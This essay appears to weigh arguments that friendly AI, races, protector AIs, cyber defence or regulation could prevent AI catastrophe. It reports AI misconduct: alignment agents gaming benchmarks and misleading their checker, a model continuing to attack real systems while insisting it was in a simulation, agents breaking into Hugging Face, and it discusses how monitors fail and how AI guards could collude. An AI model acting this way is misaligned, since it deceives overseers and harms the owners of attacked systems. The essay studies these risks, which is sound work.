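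Yudkowsky had already heard this from AI researchers, and had once said similar things himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that these researchers vividly imagine a rival beating them but not their own mistake killing everyone. He argues that being the best of the available projects is no protection, because the best project may still not be good enough. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments. He expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness before building would probably not finish first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in building a system sooner unless you know it will do good.

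The objection that a friendly AI will come first holds only if its builders can give an AI good goals, can tell that they have succeeded, and can stay ahead of other developers for as long as this extra work takes.

### Can anyone make an AI friendly?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers will fail to make a friendly AI in the first place. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their book, considers the proposal that "good guys" should take the lead, and rejects it on the grounds that an AI doesn't take on the preferences of whoever builds it. They argue that AI engineers are in a worse position than the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who neglected their safety manuals but at least had them, and whose reactor was well understood. Nobody has a manual for AI based on an understanding of what goes on inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it doesn't matter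 who wins the race to build it.

Their premise is sound. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face in July. But their conclusion follows only if careful work also makes almost no difference. Suppose a careful team has a 30% chance of making a superintelligence friendly and a careless team has a 10% chance. Anyone who could stop the race should still do so, because disaster is the most likely outcome whichever team wins. But if nobody can stop it, we are three times as likely to survive a win by the careful team as a win by the careless one.

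It is also unclear what values the careful team should give its AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built machines that pursued Greek values forever, including their acceptance of slavery. Our own values are presumably flawed too, so an AI that copied them might lock in our mistakes. One proposal is to have the machine work out what we would want if we knew more and were wiser. That is far more ambitious than getting a chatbot to stop lying, and most of the optimistic evidence comes from problems like lying, where developers can measure the chatbot's behavior.

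The best recent example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI agents could do some of the alignment work themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, seeking power, and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent shared the result so the others could build on it.

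The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If a model gives honest answers in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the appropriate root, so that an agent could not neglect one benchmark to do well on the rest. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and did not let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

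The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. In each case, the top method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in conversations that an automated auditor designed to provoke it.

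Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures that the humans worked on. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, highlights the result on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. This comparison favors the agents because it sets their best methods against the average human one. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller advantage. The humans also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and includes some luck. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150.

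If each generation of AI can align a stronger successor, developers may not need to understand superintelligence themselves. The most relevant experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some training of this kind before Sonnet 5 began working on it.

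These results are evidence against the claim that developers have almost no idea how to change a model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would have good goals. Chen and colleagues measured only known failures that could be tested for. They did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training in which OpenAI's models had learned to cheat. They also note that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes every experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

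### How would the builders know?

A developer who built a friendly AI but could not tell it from an unfriendly one would have no good reason to trust it with anything important. Testing gives only limited assurance. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. That is a poor guarantee when a single failure could be catastrophic, and it holds only if the tests resemble the situations the model will face later.

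Some of the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study cheated, which is another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods submitted. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In ten it made training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that checked its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the attempts became a method that the study reports. But the monitor that looked for cheating also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to escape detection. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

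Chen and colleagues also report an objection from Aleksandr Bowkis and others. Where no benchmark exists, people have to judge whether alignment work has succeeded, and if they judge badly, they can miss an automated researcher's errors. Making a superintelligence friendly is this kind of problem, because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a careful developer can misjudge a model that already exists. Its pre-release audits gave no warning that Claude models would behave as badly as they did in the break-ins disclosed in July. The company first judged the break-ins to be closer to operational failures, largely because Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

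Its investigators had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of the evidence without the surrounding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The internal model that had stopped when it recognised a real target also looks less reassuring, because it carried on in most of the re-runs.

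One of the monitors Anthropic built to catch such behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it reads the model's reasoning, and that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards would have worked, including a live monitor and the filters on one of Anthropic's products. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to escape oversight.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show what they would do in a real setting. A developer could keep reducing this rate for years without learning whether its models had become more trustworthy or just better at recognising tests.

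### How long do leads last?

How far ahead a developer is depends on how you measure it. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

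That median measures how long a single model stays in the lead. A company may remain ahead for much longer than seven weeks by replacing its own leading model. The index also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, such as Anthropic's internal research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5. So although the index shows that rivals are close together, it doesn't show who is ahead inside the laboratories or by how much.

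Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have been somewhat further behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap could matter more than the one between companies, because a few companies might agree to wait for each other's safety work, but anyone with enough computing power can use a dangerous capability once an open-weight model has it.

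Whether seven weeks or four months is enough depends on what the builders need to do. The automated researchers found their fixes in a few days, but finding out what has gone wrong takes longer. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its break-ins for an initial eight weeks, which is longer than the median stay at the top. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic learned of it only in August, after its first search of its records had missed it. By Epoch's measure, those seven months were long enough for open-weight developers to catch up with the best closed models of January. A developer that wanted to be confident in its model before using it to protect the world would have needed a much longer lead than anyone seems to have had.

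A short lead might matter more in the future. Shulman (2011) argued that if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, a rival only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. He thought a lead of many generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let the leader disarm nuclear-armed rivals. He also looked at the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, but it did not prevent the Soviet bomb. Judging by that example, a lead of months would protect nobody unless progress became much faster.

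In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson describes a debate in which Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson argued that they would not. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, though Hanson thought the votes were little evidence of who was right. His view weakens both the case for friendly AI and the case for doom, because if arriving first brings no great power, a friendly AI cannot protect everyone just by being first, and the first dangerous AI cannot seize the world either.

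### A race in which safety costs speed

A developer can also lose its lead by being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

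Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The other team may take no precautions at all, since it has nothing to lose. To stay in front, the leader can give up at most 0.3 of its capability for safety, so its safety level is at most 0.3 and the chance of disaster is at least 70%.

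Lower enmity makes the rival more cautious. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level below 0.3, which gives it a less than 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it is better off holding back. The leader can therefore choose a safety level twice as high with the same lead. In general, its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

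Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. If no team knows even its own capability, each one weighs the gain from a small reduction in safety against the added risk. A reduction of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has a 1/n chance of happening when there are n equal teams. The gain and loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

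With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information usually make the race more dangerous here. Information adds to the danger because a team that knows a rival is just behind it has a reason to cut its precautions. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut their precautions, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

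When Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought AI developers knew almost nothing, because nobody could say how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 can look up their rivals' released models on a public index. The paper's model implies that this makes the race more dangerous, although secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

### How well does the model fit 2026?

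The model measures a lead in units of capability, while Epoch's figures are in weeks, so comparing them requires an assumption about how long safety work would delay the leader. Suppose complete safety would take an extra 28 weeks. A seven-week lead then counts as 0.25 in the model, and at full enmity the chance of disaster is 75%. If automated research cut the delay to 14 weeks, the same lead would count as 0.5 and the risk would fall to 50%. But if AI also helped rivals catch up in half the time, the lead would shrink to three and a half weeks and the risk would return to 75%. Automated alignment research therefore helps a careful leader only if it speeds up safety work more than it helps rivals catch up.

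Full enmity is an extreme assumption. It means that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and few people at OpenAI or Anthropic can really believe that. The founders' stated purpose, to make AI go well for everyone, implies low enmity, and with an enmity of 0.25, the seven-week lead in the first example would allow complete safety. Commercial and national rivalry tend to increase enmity. Nobody can measure it directly, though it matters as much in the model as the length of the lead.

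Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one team wins, and that each team picks its safety level once and knows what it is. Anthropic did not know how safe Mythos 5 was. A developer without that knowledge may take a serious risk without deciding to, and reducing enmity would not help. Armstrong and colleagues' most important assumption is that a team can reach complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. If the highest safety level that anyone can now reach is 0.05, a longer lead is useful only if the team uses it to discover something new.

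In its assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", partly because safety research needs time to keep up with capabilities. The model can be used to show why a developer might want this and yet not slow down alone. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 1, and both teams promise complete safety. If both keep their promises, the leader wins and there is no disaster. But the other team places no value on the leader's victory, and it could win by secretly lowering its safety to just under 0.7, which gives it almost a 70% chance of success. It will keep its promise only if somebody can check, or if the enmity is no greater than 0.3. For similar reasons, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and making agreements.

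Anthropic's statement of support for coordination does not slow anyone down, and the company may have a commercial interest in slowing its rivals. But the statement suggests that Anthropic, one of the companies founded to be careful, does not expect its own carefulness to be enough, and that people who rely on a friendly AI arriving first are more confident in that outcome than Anthropic seems to be.

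Anthropic has also published the software for its automated researchers for other developers to use in aligning their own models. The race model leaves out this kind of sharing because it assumes that safety always slows a team down and never spreads to other teams. In his 2008 paper, Yudkowsky considered a world in which developers copy each other's successes and most AI systems turn out friendly as a result. It would then matter much less who came first. He thought this could work only if no single careless developer could cause a global catastrophe, which depends on whether the friendly systems could contain a dangerous one.

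## Would friendly AIs hold dangerous ones in check?

*AIShield*, a document by Bach, Berleant and Potapov for the non-profit Lifeboat Foundation, states the objection this way: "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI." It also says the first AI with general human-level abilities will probably not be friendly, so the friendly one may have to overcome a rival that already exists.

A single friendly AI could become powerful enough to stop every dangerous one, but it might then have too much power. Alternatively, many AIs could keep each other in check with none of them in charge, though they might not have enough power to stop a dangerous one.

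### A single protector

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a protector in detail in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argues that technology lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, that nobody can halt this trend, and that nobody knows how to make a vastly superhuman AI safe. He therefore suggests first building a weaker AI to keep order while people work on that safety problem. This AI would be about as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, and it would control robots, factories and self-driving cars.

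The protector's built-in goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from rewriting its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. Within 200 years, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel admits that the 200-year limit is arbitrary and the scheme odious, but he also considers government odious and still thinks it necessary.

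Stopping every rival for that long would be very hard. Suppose somebody makes one serious attempt a year to build a dangerous superintelligence. A protector with a 99% chance of stopping each attempt has only a 13% chance of stopping all 200. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. It might still defeat a rival that it discovered late, but relying on that would be risky. The protector would therefore need to see inside almost every large data centre and research group, and be able to shut them down even if the local government objected.

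Goertzel accepts that either one party would have to install the protector without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely. Installing it unilaterally amounts to seizing control of the world, and any state that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack. Cooperation is less frightening, but governments that could agree to install such a protector could perhaps also agree not to build dangerous AI, and then they might not need it.

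Goertzel thinks a protector would be much easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, because its goals would not have to survive radical self-improvement. He had in mind software with an explicit list of goals, and conceded that the task might be harder if the designers understood their system poorly, as developers of today's models do. He also dismisses Omohundro's argument about power-seeking because he thinks it applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength. But the off-switch example involves a person who might interfere, not a competitor. When he imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw after the protector is running, his whole answer is "Oops." The inhibition that keeps the protector's goals from changing would also keep any mistake in them.

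### A kind master

Even a protector that worked perfectly might be a bad thing to have. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people living under a superintelligence would be unfree even if it were benevolent. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which you are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never use it. A dog with a kind owner is unfree in this sense, because it can roam the house only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow expects that people would also try to please a superintelligence, as pets try to please the people who feed them.

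One reply is that the protector could answer to elected institutions, carrying out a parliament's decisions much as a civil service does. Goertzel's plan includes something similar, since he wants an open, international and democratic community to build the protector. Sparrow sees some merit in an AI that acts only after listening to public deliberation. But he objects that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them, while they could not overthrow a superintelligence, which would obey parliament only because it wanted to. He would accept a protector that could not act against our interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. If its fixed idea of our interests were wrong, nobody could correct it.

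Elected institutions could keep a working off switch for the protector AI. This would answer much of Sparrow's objection but weaken the protection, because anyone planning a dangerous AI could start by bribing, deceiving or overthrowing whoever controlled the switch. Requiring several governments to agree before using it would make the switch harder for enemies to capture, but also harder for citizens to use if the protector went wrong.

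In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) questions whether we should want to be completely free. He argues that, by Sparrow's reasoning, we should also hope that God does not exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere with us and we could not prevent it. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity and people decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten them. He prefers a friendly AI that can stop them to one that can't. He thinks we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to interfere for the right reasons, and notes that most of us accept parents having this kind of power over their children.

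Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler, and his example assumes that it judges correctly. Sparrow's objection shows that a protector could prevent extinction and still leave humanity with no control over its future. Most people would probably prefer a kind master to extinction, so the protector would still have some value. Goertzel's plan avoids a permanent loss of control only if the handover after 200 years goes well. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a protector that would hold back superintelligence forever.

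### A machine built to destroy another

In his half-serious Facebook post of 2016, LeCun also wrote that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. People are already good at making machines that are superhuman at one thing, such as a $30 toy that beats its owner at chess. He expected the narrow AI to win if both had equal computing resources, because the general AI would also have to spend resources on taking over the world. Muehlhauser replied to the rest of the post but chose not to answer this part.

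A friendly AI can have an advantage if it specialises in stopping dangerous ones. Suppose that each AI has 100 units of computing power, and the dangerous one uses 60 for its takeover and 40 to defend itself, while the friendly one can use all 100 to attack it. If an attacker needs twice the resources of a defender, the friendly AI needs 80 units and can win. If an attacker needs three times as much, the friendly AI needs 120 and loses.

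The assumption of equal resources is also doubtful. An AI that hid its intentions while it gathered computing power could be far ahead by the time anyone built a specialist. A general AI might also persuade people to turn the specialist off, just as an owner who loses to the chess toy can still remove its batteries. Finally, LeCun's plan works best if AI systems are easy to destroy, but then a dangerous AI could easily destroy the friendly ones.

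### Would many AIs uphold the law?

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the position that AIs would hold each other in check out of self-interest. If developers build many AIs at about the same time, each may prefer to work within existing laws and markets, because an AI that helped take away human property would set a precedent for taking its own. The AIs would therefore protect our rights to protect theirs, and would together prevent any one of them from taking over.

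Suppose an AI owns 10 units of property and could gain 2 by helping to seize everything people own. If the seizure creates more than a one in five chance that other AIs will later take its 10 units, the AI is better off leaving us alone. The argument works best when some AIs are much weaker than others, because the weak ones have good reason to fear that they will be next.

It works less well if the AIs can draw a clear line between themselves and us. Bengio mentions the European invasion of the Americas as an example of what can happen to a group with weaker technology. European settlers enforced property laws among themselves but still took land from the people who already lived there. The law also protects only what people still own. In the slow takeover that Grace describes, AIs could come to own almost everything by earning it legally.

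### Attack and defence

Some people expect good AIs to defeat bad ones because there are more good people than bad. Bengio answers that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that a majority of good AIs could still lose. The result depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending.

Suppose friendly AIs have 99 times the resources of dangerous ones. They can stop every attack if defence costs less than 99 times as much as attack. But if stopping a $1 million attack costs $1 billion, they can't stop them all. The attacker can also choose the method, so friendly AIs need to be able to defend against the most dangerous method.

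### A head start in computer security

In computer security, defenders can search their own software for flaws and repair them before anyone attacks. They can also easily copy each repair to every machine. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to use these advantages by giving their strongest hacking capabilities to selected defenders first.

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

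By July, Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the figures come from Anthropic's own survey of 33 organisations, and gives a total of more than 9,300 patches so far. That is about 7% of the flaws Anthropic and its partners had found.

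Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Only 217 of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In about two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These numbers may make the situation look worse than it is. Garrity (2026) notes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while its public ledger showed 202. Many findings may also be unimportant or wrong. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude considered 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers considered only 51.3% that serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program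 for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

The main bottleneck is the human work of checking each report, writing a patch and getting users to install it. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims because it withholds the details. Anthropic says it withholds them so that attackers cannot use unpatched flaws.

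OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In September, the company placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this level as being for models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. In November, OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it considers better than Astra at most cybersecurity tasks.

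OpenAI had already used GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), CyberScoop describes the results as 948 vulnerabilities, all now patched, while TechCrunch describes them as 948 potential issues for which OpenAI prepared patches, at a cost of $1.2 million. Either way, OpenAI seems to have avoided some of Anthropic's difficulties by supplying patches along with its reports. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the Polish agency CERT Polska also used the company's models to help find six flaws in router software, and the manufacturer's fixes blocked attacks that the agency had observed.

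Fixing only some flaws can still help, because an attack on a well-designed system often has to combine several. If an attack needs five flaws and defenders have repaired a random fifth of all flaws, it works only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Partial repair helps much less when any one flaw is enough, since fixing 200 of 1,000 flaws leaves 800 ways in. The defenders' head start is also short, because open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

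### Why biology is harder to defend

Bengio thinks a rogue AI would probably choose a biological weapon, because it could prepare one secretly and release it all at once while defenders were still looking for a cure. Suppose each infected person infects three others. The outbreak would then shrink only when more than two-thirds of people were immune, or more than five billion people worldwide. The attacker would need to succeed only once, while the defenders would have to design a vaccine, make billions of doses and vaccinate people who may live far from a clinic or be unwilling. A friendly AI might design the vaccine in a day, but manufacturing and delivery would take much longer.

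Bengio argues that the main reason countries seldom use biological weapons is that a pathogen might spread back to the attacker's own people, and might mutate so that the attacker's cure no longer worked. This risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, unless the AI still needed people to run its power stations, so the deterrent may last for some time.

Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Cleaner indoor air and good masks could reduce the number of people each case infects. If that number fell from 3 to 1.5, the share of people who needed immunity to stop the spread would fall from two-thirds to one-third. Societies could prepare these defences years in advance, which is a good reason to develop defensive technology before AI makes attacks easier. But somebody would have to install air-cleaning equipment in buildings all over the world, and experience with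 open-source software suggests that people can know about a weakness for months without fixing it.

### Would the defenders stay on our side?

A balance of power works only if the AIs are independent of each other. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes this assumption in its scenario, where the AIs have no special ability to coordinate. But companies run many copies of the same model, and an attack that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Models from different companies may share some weaknesses too, because they learn from much of the same text.

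The AIs might also cooperate against us. Copies of a model that all want the same outcome for the world could work together without bargaining. If each copy cares only about its own reward, a dangerous AI would have to bribe the copies guarding against it. Suppose a guard gets 1 unit of reward for reporting a plot, and the plotter promises it 5 if the plot succeeds. The guard should accept if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the plot will succeed and the plotter will keep its promise. A plotter that had won would have little reason to keep its promise, so distrust between AIs gives us some protection. That protection would disappear if AIs learned to verify each other's goals.

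Plotters must also keep their plan secret, and a single informer can ruin it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none of them did would be about six in a million. Yet about that many of OpenAI's agents used the message board in July, and none alerted a human. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents influenced each other. Developers could reward agents for reporting misconduct, and could use guards from another company that have no contact with the agents they watch. These precautions would make collusion harder, but developers would lose some of the benefits of letting AIs work together.

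### Defenders that follow the rules

A friendly AI might also lose because it respects limits that its opponent ignores. It would ask before entering someone else's computer and try not to harm bystanders. Suppose an attack takes four hours to spread from one company to another, and a friendly AI notices it after one hour. The AI has three hours to stop the spread, but if it must wait six hours for permission, the attack will reach the second company three hours before it can act.

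Restrictions on today's models already cause a mild form of this problem. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers think the limits on one level of OpenAI's programme put them at a disadvantage to attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic has responded by offering three levels of access. The least restricted is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids, and CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation.

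Police forces follow rules that criminals ignore, and they often succeed because they have more resources and the public helps them. Friendly AIs could have the same advantages, but these would matter less if a single fast attack could decide the outcome. Developers could lift the limits on friendly AIs in an emergency, but an AI that may enter any computer on its own judgement would be close to Goertzel's protector, and Sparrow's objection would apply to it. Repairing software before an attack avoids most of this problem, because a friendly AI can fix its owner's software without breaking any rules. To protect everyone else's software, it needs the maintainers to cooperate, and some of them have already asked Anthropic to slow down.

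## Will governments act before a catastrophe?

A government can order a company to fix flawed software or stop training a model, whereas a friendly AI that finds a flaw in somebody else's software has to ask for a repair. People who raise the regulation objection expect governments to use these powers in time, and to try harder as the danger looks worse.

### Faith in a late rally

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made this argument in June 2025 when an interviewer asked him how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he says the danger has a "self-modulating aspect", because humanity can solve a problem once people work on it together. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self modulating safety theory* (2025) quotes him as calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though the sentence in the transcript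 is muddled and could mean the opposite. Either way, the argument is reasonable. A forecast of AI catastrophe that leaves out people's reactions may be too high, just as a forecast of road deaths would be far too high if it assumed that nobody ever brakes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we will have time to act. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to earlier ones. Narayanan separates AI methods from applications and from adoption, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which announced a talk by him. A laboratory may discover a better way of training models in a month, but somebody still has to turn it into a product for hospitals, for example, and the hospitals have to test it, retrain their staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan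 writes that the transformative effects of AI unfold "over decades" and that, on catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track". He recommends making society more resilient and helping AI to spread.

A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with past technologies. Slow adoption protects people from harm that arises when hospitals, banks and armies use AI, but it gives much less protection against a model that causes harm from inside the laboratory. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer had to adopt it first.

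### Four technologies that governments tried to control

Optimists usually mention aviation first. In the United States, aircraft makers asked for regulation in the 1920s because crashes were frightening passengers away, and Congress passed the first federal law in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A larger reform followed a collision over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, which killed all 128 people on two airliners. Congress created a single federal agency for air safety in August 1958, after two more mid-air collisions that spring. Regulators now approve each aircraft design before it carries passengers, license pilots and inspect airlines, and separate investigators look into every serious accident. This system made flying extremely safe, but it relied on learning from crashes, which was possible because each one killed only a tiny fraction of humanity. It also depends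 on regulators checking aircraft themselves. The US agency had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for acting early. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, 13 years after the first warning. Members report how much of these chemicals they produce and use, they restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, and a fund helps poorer countries to switch. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the gases in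 the atmosphere. In 2018, they noticed that emissions of one banned gas had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

Governments limited CFCs because of a scientific prediction, before anyone could count the deaths, and the regulation objection depends on them doing the same with AI. But it helped that a small number of companies made most CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that promises the same profits, although a government that halted the training of new models could let people keep using existing ones.

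Governments agreed on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after the weapons had been used. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities in August 1945. The next year it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, nearly 23 years after the bombings and almost six years after the Cuban missile crisis. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors track nuclear material using accounts, seals and cameras, but they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

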